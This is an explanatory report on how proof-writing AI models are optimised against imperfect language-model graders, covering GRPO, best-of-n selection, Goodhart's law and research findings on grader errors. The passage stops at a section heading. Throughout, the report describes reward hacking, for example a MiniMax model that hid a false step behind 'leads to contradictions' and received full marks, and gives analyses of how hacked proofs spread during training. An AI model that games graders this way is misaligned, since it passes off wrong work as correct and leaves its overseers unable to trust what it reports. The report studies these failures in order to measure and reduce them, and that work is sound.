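# Over-optimisation against imperfect proof graders in AI mathematical reasoning

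## Why proofs need a grader, and how a model is optimised against one

Over-optimisation against a proof grader can occur when developers train or run AI systems that write mathematical proofs. A proof can't be checked against an answer key as a sum can, so an automated grader, usually itself a language model, reads each proof and scores it. Developers then train the proof-writing model to raise that score, or have it write many proofs and keep the one that scores highest. Graders make mistakes, and with enough optimisation the process finds wrong proofs that the grader accepts. The score can then keep rising while correctness stalls or falls.

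*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) documents such a proof from a training run at the Chinese AI company MiniMax. The problem, from a 2010 Russian school olympiad, concerns the positive integers that do not equal (x² − 1)/(y² − 1) for any integers x and y greater than 1. The model claimed that m² is such an integer for every odd number m from 3 upwards. Instead of proving this, which was the hard part, the model wrote that substituting and simplifying "leads to contradictions" and that no way of factoring m² − 1 gives a usable y. The grader gave the proof 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a second, independent grader gave it 0.1.

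The claim is false. For m = 15 the equation becomes (15y − x)(15y + x) = 224, and the factors 4 and 56 give y = 2 and x = 26. So 225 = (26² − 1)/(2² − 1), which anyone who carried out the missing step would have found. Chen and colleagues class the example as a "semantic shortcut", in which the model writes a phrase such as "it can be shown" in place of the difficult work, and the surrounding text is sound enough that the reader can miss the gap.

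The proof's final answer, that there are infinitely many such integers, is correct (the squares of the odd primes are enough to show this), so a check of the answer alone would also have passed this proof. The second grader rejected the proof, but for an invalid reason. It offered 9 = (5² − 1)/(2² − 1) as a counterexample, but that fraction equals 8.

### Final answers and proofs

The answer to a final-answer problem is a number, a set or an expression, and checking a solution means comparing its last line with a key. The comparison must allow for differences in form, since "all real numbers except −4" and the same set in interval notation are the same answer. Language models handle this well. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the final answer from each solution and compare it with the key. Judged against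 human grading, it accepted 1 of 275 wrong answers and rejected 8 of 525 right ones.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why none of this carries over to proofs. First, many proof problems have no final answer to check. One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), for example, states a fact about the digits of nᵏ in base 2n and asks for a proof, so only the argument can be graded. Second, when a problem does have an answer, a solution with serious errors can still reach it. Code is easier to check because it can be run against tests. The nearest mathematical equivalent is a formal proof checker such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer tests whether every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic and from results already established. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem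 Proving* (2026) describes a set-up in which a server compiles the whole proof and returns success, error messages or a notice that the proof contains "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

Right answers hide bad reasoning often enough to matter for training, according to *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Models trained with final-answer rewards still frequently wrote invalid proofs, and when asked to judge proofs, they tended to accept ones with obvious flaws. More recently, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that the gap between getting the answer right and getting the reasoning right is smaller in the best and largest models.

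Models that are good at solving problems can still be poor at judging solutions. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, took final-answer problems with correct solutions and damaged the reasoning while keeping the right answer. They deleted a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, removed an essential step or substituted a circular argument. Nine reasoning models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra, passed between 17% and 48% of the damaged solutions as flawless. Their reasoning traces suggest this happened because they often solved the problem themselves and approved the solution when its final answer matched theirs. When the researchers replaced the internal representation of the right answer with that of a wrong one in four open-weight models, a substantial share of verdicts flipped.

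Some of these flaws are milder than others. Shuffled steps are arguably a fault of presentation, and the 195 people who took a version of the test were close to chance at spotting missing steps. Still, the result means that a grader supposed to read the whole proof may in effect be checking only the final answer, which is useless when the answer is easy to guess.

### What a proof grader works with

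In this report, the generator is the model that writes proofs or answers, called the policy during training. The grader is the model that scores those proofs or answers, and the grader score is the number it produces. Papers use different names for both models, and many call the grader a verifier, judge, evaluator or reward model.

Most proof graders borrow the scale of the International Mathematical Olympiad, which awards each problem 0 to 7 points. Luong and colleagues reduce it to four grades:

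| Points | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 7 | Fully correct, rigorous and complete |
| 6 | Almost correct, with minor errors |
| 1 | Mostly incorrect, with some relevant results |
| 0 | Completely incorrect or irrelevant |

Their human experts could still give any whole number in between. Because of the jump from 6 to 1, nearly all the points depend on whether a gap counts as minor, and a phrase like "after simplification" can lead the grader to treat it as minor. Other systems are coarser. Shao and colleagues use only three scores: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with small errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one.

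A grader can work from the problem and the proof alone, but developers often also give it a reference solution or a marking scheme. A reference solution is a known correct solution to the same problem. A marking scheme, or rubric, lists the steps that earn points and the faults that lose them. Ma and colleagues print one for a USAMO problem, which is to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. It gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for a counting argument, 2 for deducing that two neighbouring coefficients are zero, and 2 for proving that no polynomial with that property has only distinct real roots. A proof with a flawed final lemma gets at most 5 of the 7 points, and merely naming theorems earns none.

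A language model drafted that scheme from reference solutions, and the human experts treated it as a guide, because a valid proof may take a route the scheme does not cover. But a grader with enough latitude to recognise unfamiliar routes to a checkpoint can also credit a checkpoint that the proof only mentions.

### Selecting attempts and training the generator

The simpler way to optimise against a grader is best-of-n, which leaves the generator unchanged. The generator writes n attempts at a problem, the grader scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. To test how well this works, Ma and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and had human experts mark all 464. For any n up to 16, they could then compare the human mark of the proof the grader picked with that of the best of the n proofs.

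Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the generator itself. The method that recurs in work on mathematics is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One round runs as follows:

1. The generator writes a group of G attempts at the same problem.
2. The grader scores each attempt, giving the scores r₁ to r_G.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
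4. It divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result is the attempt's advantage.
5. It adjusts the generator so that the text of attempts with a positive advantage becomes more probable and the text of attempts with a negative advantage less so, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

In symbols, the advantage of attempt i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

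In this basic form, every token (word or word fragment) in an attempt receives the same advantage, so the algorithm gives no extra credit to the lines of a proof that earned the marks. The full method also limits how much one update can change the generator and penalises drift from a reference copy of it.

Suppose four attempts at a problem score 7, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.9, so the advantages are about 1.7, −0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. Now suppose the 7 went to a proof with a gap in it, and the 1 to an honest attempt that proved a useful partial result and stopped. GRPO uses only the scores, so its update makes the proof with the gap more likely and the honest attempt less likely.

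Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse on hard problems. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the division enlarges advantages when nearly all attempts in a group fail or nearly all succeed. If one attempt out of G gets full marks and the rest get zero, its advantage is √(G − 1), or 3.9 for a group of 16. If half the group gets full marks, each of those attempts has an advantage of 1. A lone success on a problem that the generator otherwise cannot solve is therefore reinforced very strongly, even though it is rather likely to be a grading mistake. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* explains that the later variant Dr. GRPO drops the division. This cuts the ratio between the two advantages from 3.9 to about 1.9. In either variant, a group whose attempts all get the same score provides no learning signal.

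*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write full proofs. Each batch contained 16 attempts at each of 64 problems, and a 20-billion-parameter model graded all 1,024 proofs from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme for each problem. No human could read proofs at that rate, so in practice the grader's scores determine what the generator learns.

### Mistakes that optimisation finds

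To know whether a rising grader score means better mathematics, researchers need a second measure that is not used in the optimisation. This measure is called the gold standard, and it can be expert marks or a hidden answer key, for example. It only has to be more trustworthy than the grader, and it is rarely perfect. When two or more of the experts working with Ma and colleagues marked the same proof, they agreed to within one point 87.5% of the time.

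A false positive is a wrong proof or answer, judged by the gold standard, that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a correct one that it rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong proofs or answers that the grader accepts. If grades are on a scale, these definitions need cut-offs. MiniMax's *MaxProof*, the company's own article on its training runs, counts a false positive when the training grader gives at least 0.7 out of 1 and an independent grader gives at most 0.3. This leaves out proofs that the independent grader scores in the middle, so a definition that included them would give a higher figure.

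Chen and colleagues argue that false positives do more damage in training than false negatives. A false positive can become a pattern the generator learns to reproduce, whereas a false negative usually loses one good attempt among many. This seems broadly right, but it slightly understates the harm of false negatives. Under GRPO, a correct proof that scores below its group's mean gets a negative advantage, so the generator learns to avoid it.

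Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. It applies to proof graders because some of their mistakes are repeatable, and optimisation leads a model towards those. A tired examiner who misreads a line makes an ordinary mistake, which the next student cannot count on. A blind spot is a kind of wrong proof that the grader reliably accepts. Such proofs may be very rare among those that developers use to test the grader, in which case the blind spot will barely affect the test results.

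Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of a generator's wrong proofs hide the hard step behind a stock phrase, and that the grader accepts 90% of those and no other wrong proofs. Its false-positive rate is 0.9%, which looks excellent. But if best-of-n samples a hundred independent attempts at a problem the generator cannot solve, the grader will accept at least one wrong proof about 60% of the time. In training, each accepted wrong proof makes the stock phrase more common. Once half of the wrong proofs contain it, the unchanged grader has a false-positive rate of 45%.

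## What the mathematics of selection predicts

The share of a grader's accepted proofs that are correct depends on how often the generator succeeds, as well as on the grader's error rates. Suppose 2% of the generator's proofs of a hard problem are correct, and the grader accepts 90% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, the grader accepts 18 of the 20 correct ones and 49 of the 980 wrong ones, so only 18 of the 67 accepted proofs, about 27%, are correct. If half of the generator's proofs were correct, the figure would be about 95%. Testing a grader on an even mix of correct and wrong proofs will therefore make its acceptances look far more reliable than they are on problems the generator rarely solves.

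The share of accepted proofs that are correct is the grader's precision. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) points out that this is also the limit on the accuracy resampling can achieve. In this example, a system that keeps sampling until the grader accepts a proof will return a correct one 27% of the time, however much computing power it has.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses the same process with a fixed number of attempts. The generator writes n proofs, and the system returns a random one of those the grader accepts, or nothing if it accepts none. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, τ the share of correct proofs the grader accepts, and f its false-positive rate. The chance of returning a correct proof is then

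$$S_n = \frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right), \qquad s = \tau p + f(1-p)$$

where s is the chance that the grader accepts an attempt. With the numbers above, this gives 13% for 10 attempts and 26% for 50. A grader with no false positives, but otherwise the same, would give 17% and 60%. The mistakes cost little when n is small, and they set the ceiling when n is large.

The curve flattens but never falls. Extra attempts can still do harm, though, if a wrong proof is worse than no proof. With 10 attempts, the system in the example returns a wrong proof 37% of the time and nothing 50% of the time. With 100, it almost always returns a proof, but it returns a wrong one 73% of the time. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that on coding tasks, the best number of attempts is often below 10 once false positives are penalised.

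These results assume independent attempts and fixed error rates on each problem. They also assume that the grader only accepts or rejects proofs. Best-of-n usually ranks them instead, which is riskier.

### Noise that only wastes effort

In the mildest model of ranking, the grader score and the true quality of a proof follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Measure both in standard deviations from their means. A proof with score x then has an expected quality of ρx. If m(n) is the expected value of the highest of n scores, best-of-n raises expected quality by

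$$\rho \, m(n)$$

The value of m(n) is about 1.77 for 16 attempts and 2.51 for 100. With a perfect grader, best-of-16 therefore gains 1.77 standard deviations of quality. With ρ = 0.5 it gains 0.88, and the system would need nearly 3,000 attempts to gain 1.77. As long as ρ is positive, however, the gain never shrinks as n grows.

If a score is the sum of quality and independent noise, both normally distributed, then quality accounts on average for the same share of the score's excess over the mean, however high the score is. That share is half when quality and noise have equal variance.

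### When errors have heavy tails

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows how much the effect of selecting on an imperfect measure depends on the distribution of its error. The paper models the measure as the true goal plus an error, usually independent of the goal, and studies what happens to the goal as selection keeps a smaller and smaller fraction of the top scorers. It calls Goodhart's law weak when further selection stops improving the goal and strong when further selection makes the goal worse.

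When the goal and the errors are both normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal within the top slice approaches zero extremely slowly as selection gets stronger. When the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution, the goal improves and then stays flat. When the errors follow a power law, which makes huge errors much more common, the goal rises and then drops sharply, and the correlation within the top slice turns negative.

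The negative correlation arises because, when errors follow a power law, those above x exceed it on average by an amount proportional to x. A bad candidate needs a larger error than a good one to reach the same high threshold, so on average it overshoots the threshold by more. Among the candidates that reach the threshold, the worse ones therefore tend to have higher scores.

Even so, extreme selection in this model only returns the goal to its pre-selection average. The errors are independent of the goal, so selecting on errors alone is more or less picking at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drop the independence assumption. If the errors have a heavier tail where the goal is worse, selection can push the goal below that average, without limit. They also prove that heavy-tailed errors are harmless if the goal has a still heavier tail.

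By their rule of thumb for the harmful cases, a measure with a correlation of 0.99 can safely select only the top 14%. Selecting the top 1%, roughly what best-of-100 does, would need a correlation of 0.99995. This is too pessimistic as a general rule, because in one of their own examples, with power laws for both goal and errors, harm begins only when the selected fraction is thousands of times smaller than the rule suggests.

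Proof graders differ from this model in two ways. First, their scores are bounded. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that with heavy-tailed errors, training can find policies that score extremely well but stay close to the original model and are no better than it. A bounded reward rules this out. Second, a grader's errors cannot be independent of the proof's true quality. On a scale from 0 to 7, a grader cannot overrate a proof that deserves 7, but it can overrate a worthless one by 7 points. All the large errors in a proof's favour therefore go to bad proofs, and bounding the scores does not prevent this.

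### A worked example with three kinds of proof

Suppose a generator's attempts at a problem fall into three classes:

- 10% are good and score 6.
- 89% are bad and score 2.
- 1% are bad but score 7, because they hit a blind spot.

Best-of-n picks a good proof when the n attempts include at least one 6 and no 7. The chance of no 7 is 0.99ⁿ. The chance of no 7 and no 6, so that every attempt scores 2, is 0.89ⁿ. Subtracting gives

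$$P(\text{good}) = 0.99^n - 0.89^n$$

| Attempts (n) | Chance of picking a good proof | Average score of the picked proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 5.5 |
| 23 | 0.73 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 6.6 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 7.0 |

The peak comes near n = 23. Up to that point, another attempt mainly makes the sample more likely to contain a good proof. Beyond it, the sample nearly always contains one already, and another attempt mainly makes a 7 more likely. By 300 attempts the system does worse than if it had submitted its first attempt, even though the grader score has kept rising.

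This grader is excellent by ordinary standards. It ranks a random good proof above a random bad one 98.9% of the time. If a score of 6 or more counts as acceptance, its false-positive rate is 1.1% and its precision is 91%. A system that returned a random accepted proof, as in the formula above, would level off at 0.91 instead of falling to zero, so the fall comes entirely from preferring proofs that score 7 to proofs that score 6.

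More generally, if a grader has a fixed set of possible scores and the system breaks ties at random, the chance of success approaches, as n grows, the share of correct proofs among those with the top score. In the example that share is zero. If another 2% of attempts were correct proofs with a score of 7, the share would be two thirds. The base-rate calculation therefore still applies, but only to attempts with the top score.

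The example assumes independent attempts at a single problem. The curve can look quite different when averaged over a benchmark, because results keep improving on problems where the grader has no blind spot while they decline on others.

### Competing tails

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, generalise this to continuous scores. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct attempt beats the highest-scoring wrong one. At n = 2, the typical scores of the two groups decide whether selection helps. As n grows, only their upper tails matter. If each group's scores follow a normal distribution, there are four patterns:

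| Higher average score | Wider spread | Chance of success as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Rises towards 1 |
| Wrong | Correct | Falls at first, then rises towards 1 |
| Correct | Wrong | Rises at first, then falls towards 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Falls towards 0 |

The third pattern is over-optimisation, and the three-class example behaves in the same way. For normal scores, Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point by finding where the two expected maxima meet:

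$$\log n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

Here μ is a group's mean score and σ its standard deviation, with c for correct and w for wrong attempts. The formula gives only the rough scale of the best n because it leaves out how common correct attempts are. The theory also assumes that attempts are independent and n is large. Even when correct attempts have the stronger tail, if scores are normally distributed, the failure rate falls only as a power of n with an imperfect grader, whereas it falls exponentially with a perfect selector.

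Yano and colleagues tested which pattern real graders follow by using general-purpose reward models to score 10,000 attempts for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. The tasks covered final-answer mathematics, formal theorem proving and programming, but not proofs in ordinary language. Correct attempts had the higher average score in 89% of pairs. In 71% of pairs, correct attempts had the higher average score and wrong attempts had the wider spread of scores, which is the condition for over-optimisation.

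That 71% probably overstates the danger. The turning point can come early or after more attempts than anyone could make. Putting the published averages into the formula gives roughly 20 attempts for one reward model on school-level word problems, and a number with more than thirty digits for another on competition problems. Extra variance is also harmless where it comes from very low scores, because best-of-n discards those attempts. Much of it did on the word problems, where the wrong attempts' scores were skewed downwards for all six reward models. This may help explain why average accuracy still rose up to 8,192 attempts with at least four of the six.

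Yano and colleagues also turn the formula into a stopping rule that needs no answer key. The rule fits two normal curves to the scores seen so far, treats the one with the higher mean as the correct attempts, and stops once n passes the estimated turning point. That assumption fails whenever wrong attempts score higher on average, as they did in 11% of cases. If a blind spot in the grader gave a cluster of wrong proofs high scores, the rule would treat them as the correct ones.

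### The 2022 curves and their revision

Before there was much theory of this kind, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the rise and fall directly, in general instruction-following rather than mathematics. Because human labels were too expensive, a reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the gold standard. The researchers used its labels on pairs of responses to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold-standard model's score.

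They measured the amount of optimisation by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of outputs has moved from that of the original generator. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the change in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their curves bent down later.

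For best-of-n they used the formula

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This grows very slowly, from 1.8 at n = 16 to 10 at n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to get the same improvement, so KL divergence cannot be used to compare the two methods. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists the formula as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a different estimator. The gap between the bound and the true divergence matters when grades are coarse. In the three-class example, the formula grows without limit as n increases, but the true divergence can never exceed log 100, or 4.6, because selection can at most return a proof from the 1% class every time.

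Gao and colleagues noted that independent normal noise could not have produced their curves, because the gold score never falls under such noise. They attributed most of the fall in gold score to outputs unlike those the reward model had learned from. They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that can.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of training data, for which the 2022 work had found no clean law. Let M be the number of pairwise comparisons used to train the reward model, and K the limit on KL divergence. They prove that the gain in gold score can be at most

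$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of gold scores and p now stands for the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They also construct a case that comes within a constant factor of a similar bound. The early rise with the square root of K therefore has an explanation, and so does its end. Once K exceeds roughly the logarithm of the amount of data, further optimisation has nothing left to gain. Extra data also buys surprisingly little. If the peak grows as the square root of log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies it by only 1.4.

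Developers should therefore set the limit on optimisation according to how much the grader has learned, rather than treat it as fixed. The theorem bounds the gains from optimisation but doesn't predict a decline in quality. The proof of the matching construction uses an ideal reward model, whose score is the best possible estimate of the gold score given the data. Optimising harder against that model would waste effort without lowering quality, so any fall in quality must come from a reward model that estimates the gold score less well than its data allow.

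The theory assumes independent, normally distributed gold scores and comparison pairs chosen without knowledge of those scores. The gold scores in the experiments came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model and were visibly not normal, but the law still fitted well. For the smallest reward model, it explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the law's exact form is less certain than the slow growth in peak gain. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, and did not train a policy. The law is hard to apply to a general language model prompted to grade proofs, because it was not trained on a known number of proof comparisons.

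### When training makes correctness fall

In training, the mix of proofs changes as the generator learns, so a fixed distribution of attempts is no longer a good model. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this case for a grader that only accepts or rejects. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They divide accepted responses into correct ones and hacked ones, meaning wrong responses that the grader accepts. Let a be the share of all responses that the grader accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are hacked. The share of all responses that are correct is then

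$$c = a(1-q)$$

Training pushes a up, but the reward is the same for correct and hacked responses, so nothing in it holds q down. Differentiating with respect to time gives

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = (1-q)\frac{da}{dt} - a\frac{dq}{dt}$$

Correctness falls exactly when the loss from a growing hacked share, a·dq/dt, exceeds the gain from growing acceptance, (1 − q)·da/dt. For instance, suppose the grader accepts half of all responses and 20% of those are hacked, so 40% of all responses are correct. Training then raises acceptance to 60%. Correctness rises to 42% if the hacked share grows to 30%, but falls to 36% if the hacked share grows to 40%. The break-even point is a hacked share of one third. A rising hacked share is therefore a warning, but correctness can keep improving for some time.

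Whether the hacked share grows depends on how the generator's parameters link the different kinds of response. Moya and colleagues identify two effects:

- **Hack bias.** Hacked responses contribute to the training update in proportion to their share of accepted responses. This always favours hacking, and it strengthens as hacking spreads, other things being equal.
- **Leakage.** A change that makes correct responses more likely relative to rejected ones may also make hacked responses more likely relative to correct ones. A generator that learns to write in the style of a finished proof, for example, might improve its bluffs more than its real proofs. Leakage can also be negative, in which case it works against hacking.

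The hacked share grows when the sum of the two is positive. In the simplest case, with one response of each kind and a separate adjustable parameter for each, the more common of the two accepted responses becomes more common relative to the other. If 5% of responses are correct and 10% are hacked, both increase at first, at the expense of rejected responses. If 10% are correct and 60% are hacked, correct responses become less common from the start. Both the starting frequency of a faulty pattern and the grader's tolerance of it therefore matter, which is why the exposure score multiplies them.

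The analysis assumes a fixed grader, a fixed set of problems, and smooth training on exact gradients. It also assumes that the grader accepts every correct response, which no proof grader does. The criterion applies to one moment at a time, so meeting it early in training does not mean correctness will keep falling.

Moya and colleagues also prove that training logs alone cannot show whether accepted responses are correct or hacked. Two cases can have the same grader and the same random choices, with every accepted response correct in one and some hacked in the other. The generator receives identical rewards and makes identical updates in both, so the logs are identical. A monitor that uses only those logs will raise the alarm in both cases or in neither. The result does not cover a monitor with outside knowledge, such as a mathematician who reads a sample of the proofs.

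The researchers tested the theory on a small language model that had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct, 30% hacked and 40% rejected examples. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers checked a random quarter of accepted responses against the true answer and used the results to correct each update, 95.2% were correct. Such checks are easy for digit sequences, but each check of a proof could require an expert to read the argument.

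## Best-of-n experiments, which pick the proof a grader scores highest

Best-of-n is an easy way to test how well a grader works under optimisation. Because the generator stays fixed, researchers can collect a pool of proofs once, have experts mark all of them, and then try any number of graders on the same pool. They can also test any n up to the size of the pool by drawing smaller samples from it. Training doesn't allow this reuse, because every update produces new proofs that nobody has marked. Marking the whole pool also shows how good its best proof is, so researchers can tell whether the grader missed a good proof or the generator never wrote one.

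Best-of-n also removes some shortcuts that inflate a grader's accuracy in ordinary tests. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) demonstrated these shortcuts in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, using proofs that human experts had labelled right or wrong. Their rule rejected every proof for a problem containing the word "triangle", accepted any other proof containing "---", and rejected the rest. It was 65% accurate, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The rule worked because language models often get geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the other models, put dashes between sections. In a best-of-n test, all the candidates address the same problem and come from the same generator, so such cues help little.

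### Early results on school word problems

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) is an early warning about searching over too many candidate solutions. It used GSM8K, a new collection of 8,500 school-level word problems. A generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a second model learned to predict which had the right final answer.

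When a grader with 6 billion parameters picked the best of 100 solutions from a generator of the same size, the results were slightly better than single answers from a fine-tuned model with 175 billion. Accuracy rose up to 400 solutions per problem and then started to fall. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that the search was finding wrong solutions that the grader scored highly.

Large samples were more useful when several top-scoring solutions voted on the final answer. With 100 solutions, it was best to let the top three to five vote, and with 3,200, about the top 30. Under this method, a wrong answer with a high-scoring solution wins only if enough of the other voting solutions share it. The method is harder to apply to proofs because they have no comparably simple answer to vote on.

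The turning point at 400 is probably due more to this grader than to word problems, since most of the reward models that Yano and colleagues tried on such problems kept giving better results far beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues also suspected that their graders often relied on coarse cues, because a small grader paired with a large generator did much better than a large grader paired with a small generator.

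### Sixteen proofs for each of 29 problems

The most informative experiment on full proofs is the one introduced earlier, which Ma and colleagues ran on 464 expert-marked proofs that o3 wrote for 29 problems from 2025 competitions. For each problem, two experts independently marked half of the proofs. The main grader, ProofGrader, is also o3. It grades each proof five times using a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the median grade is the score. For each n, the researchers drew many random subsets of n proofs and averaged the expert marks of the proofs the grader picked.

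| Method of picking one of 16 proofs | Average expert mark (out of 7) |
|---|---|
| Best available, according to the experts | 4.62 |
| ProofGrader | 4.14 |
| o3 asked only whether the proof is right or wrong | 2.48 |

ProofGrader's picks stayed close to the best available proofs as n grew and showed no sign of getting worse. The right-or-wrong grader may have been no better than chance. In a separate sample of one o3 proof for each 2025 problem, the average mark was about 2.8. Ma and colleagues attribute the right-or-wrong grader's poor performance to ties, because a grader with only two verdicts cannot tell an adequate proof from an excellent one.

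But the average mark doesn't show how often ProofGrader found a correct proof. Mahdavi and colleagues report that only 14 of the 29 problems had any proof that earned at least 6 points. Full marks on all 14 would account for only 98 of the roughly 134 points behind the 4.62 average, so at least a quarter of the points came from wrong proofs of the other 15 problems. Picking a 3-point proof over a 1-point proof raises the average but doesn't help someone who needs a correct proof.

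On a separate set of 435 proofs by three generators, ProofGrader overscored at least 10% of the proofs by more than one point. Ma and colleagues read a sample of its worst disagreements with experts and found that it rewarded proofs that followed the layout of the marking scheme even when the central claim was false. It also treated fatal gaps as minor omissions. In one case, it gave partial credit to a proof by DeepSeek-R1 that depended entirely on the claim that a certain function is never negative, which simple counterexamples refute.

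If over-marking were equally common in the best-of-n pool, a typical set of 16 proofs would contain one or two that were over-marked. Yet ProofGrader lost only about half a point on average, so most of these mistakes can't have put a bad proof above the best one. Giving a worthless proof two extra points does no harm if another proof in the pool deserves a 7.

Ma and colleagues also tried selectors that compare proofs in pairs. With 16 proofs, a knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons, and comparing every pair takes 120. Both methods did better than picking a proof at random, but neither did as well as ProofGrader, and some of the pairwise selectors got worse at larger n. The experiment had only 29 problems, so a small drop could be noise.

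The paper dates from October 2025 and o3 is now an old model, so a current generator and grader might do better or worse at selection. Proofs from weaker generators are easier to grade. ProofGrader's average error was 0.43 points on two small models whose proofs mostly earned zero, compared with 0.93 on the main dataset. This suggests that better generators make mistakes that are harder to spot, but graders have improved too.

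### A second look at the same proofs

Mahdavi and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, used the same 464 proofs to test two open-weight graders, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B. They also used a second set of 60 problems, each with eight proofs written by OpenAI's o4-mini. The graders scored each proof 32 times, and the final score was the average. Results varied so much between runs that the researchers repeated each experiment eight times.

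Mahdavi and colleagues did not confirm some of Ma and colleagues' conclusions. Scoring proofs individually was sometimes better than a tournament and sometimes worse, depending on the grader and the problems. Grading from 0 to 7 had no consistent advantage over right-or-wrong verdicts, and reference solutions and marking schemes did not improve selection. Proofs selected with the 0-to-7 scale did have higher average marks out of 7, which Mahdavi and colleagues interpret as a better ability to find the best incorrect proof.

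Averaging probably explains much of the disagreement over right-or-wrong grading. One yes-or-no verdict per proof sorts 16 proofs into only two groups, while an average of 32 verdicts can take 33 values and so can rank the proofs more finely. The weakness in the earlier experiment may therefore have come from using a single verdict per proof rather than from asking the grader whether the proof was right.

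Neither study is large enough to settle which method is best. One problem out of 29 changes the rate at which a selector finds a correct proof by 3.4 percentage points, so a lead that looks solid can be a difference of only one or two problems.

Mahdavi and colleagues also selected from much larger pools. Comparing every pair of 256 proofs would take 32,640 comparisons, and scoring each proof 32 times would take 8,192 grades. They instead used a knockout tournament to reduce the 256 proofs to 16, then scored only those 16 repeatedly. On problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO, which they chose because GPT-OSS-120B could only just solve it, this method returned a correct proof half the time, whereas a simpler baseline never did. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one problem.

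Results were worse on Problems 5 and 6 of the same contest. To avoid marking proofs by hand, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs by GPT-OSS-120B, a much weaker model. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven of them. Giving GPT-5 a correct solution or taking the majority of five verdicts did not fix this.

GPT-5 graded 41 of the 48 proofs correctly (85%), but every proof it accepted was wrong. If each wrong proof independently had a 7 in 48 chance of passing, at least one out of 16 would pass 92% of the time. Best-of-16 would then nearly always return an accepted proof, even on a problem that the generator can't solve.

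### A better proof left in the pool

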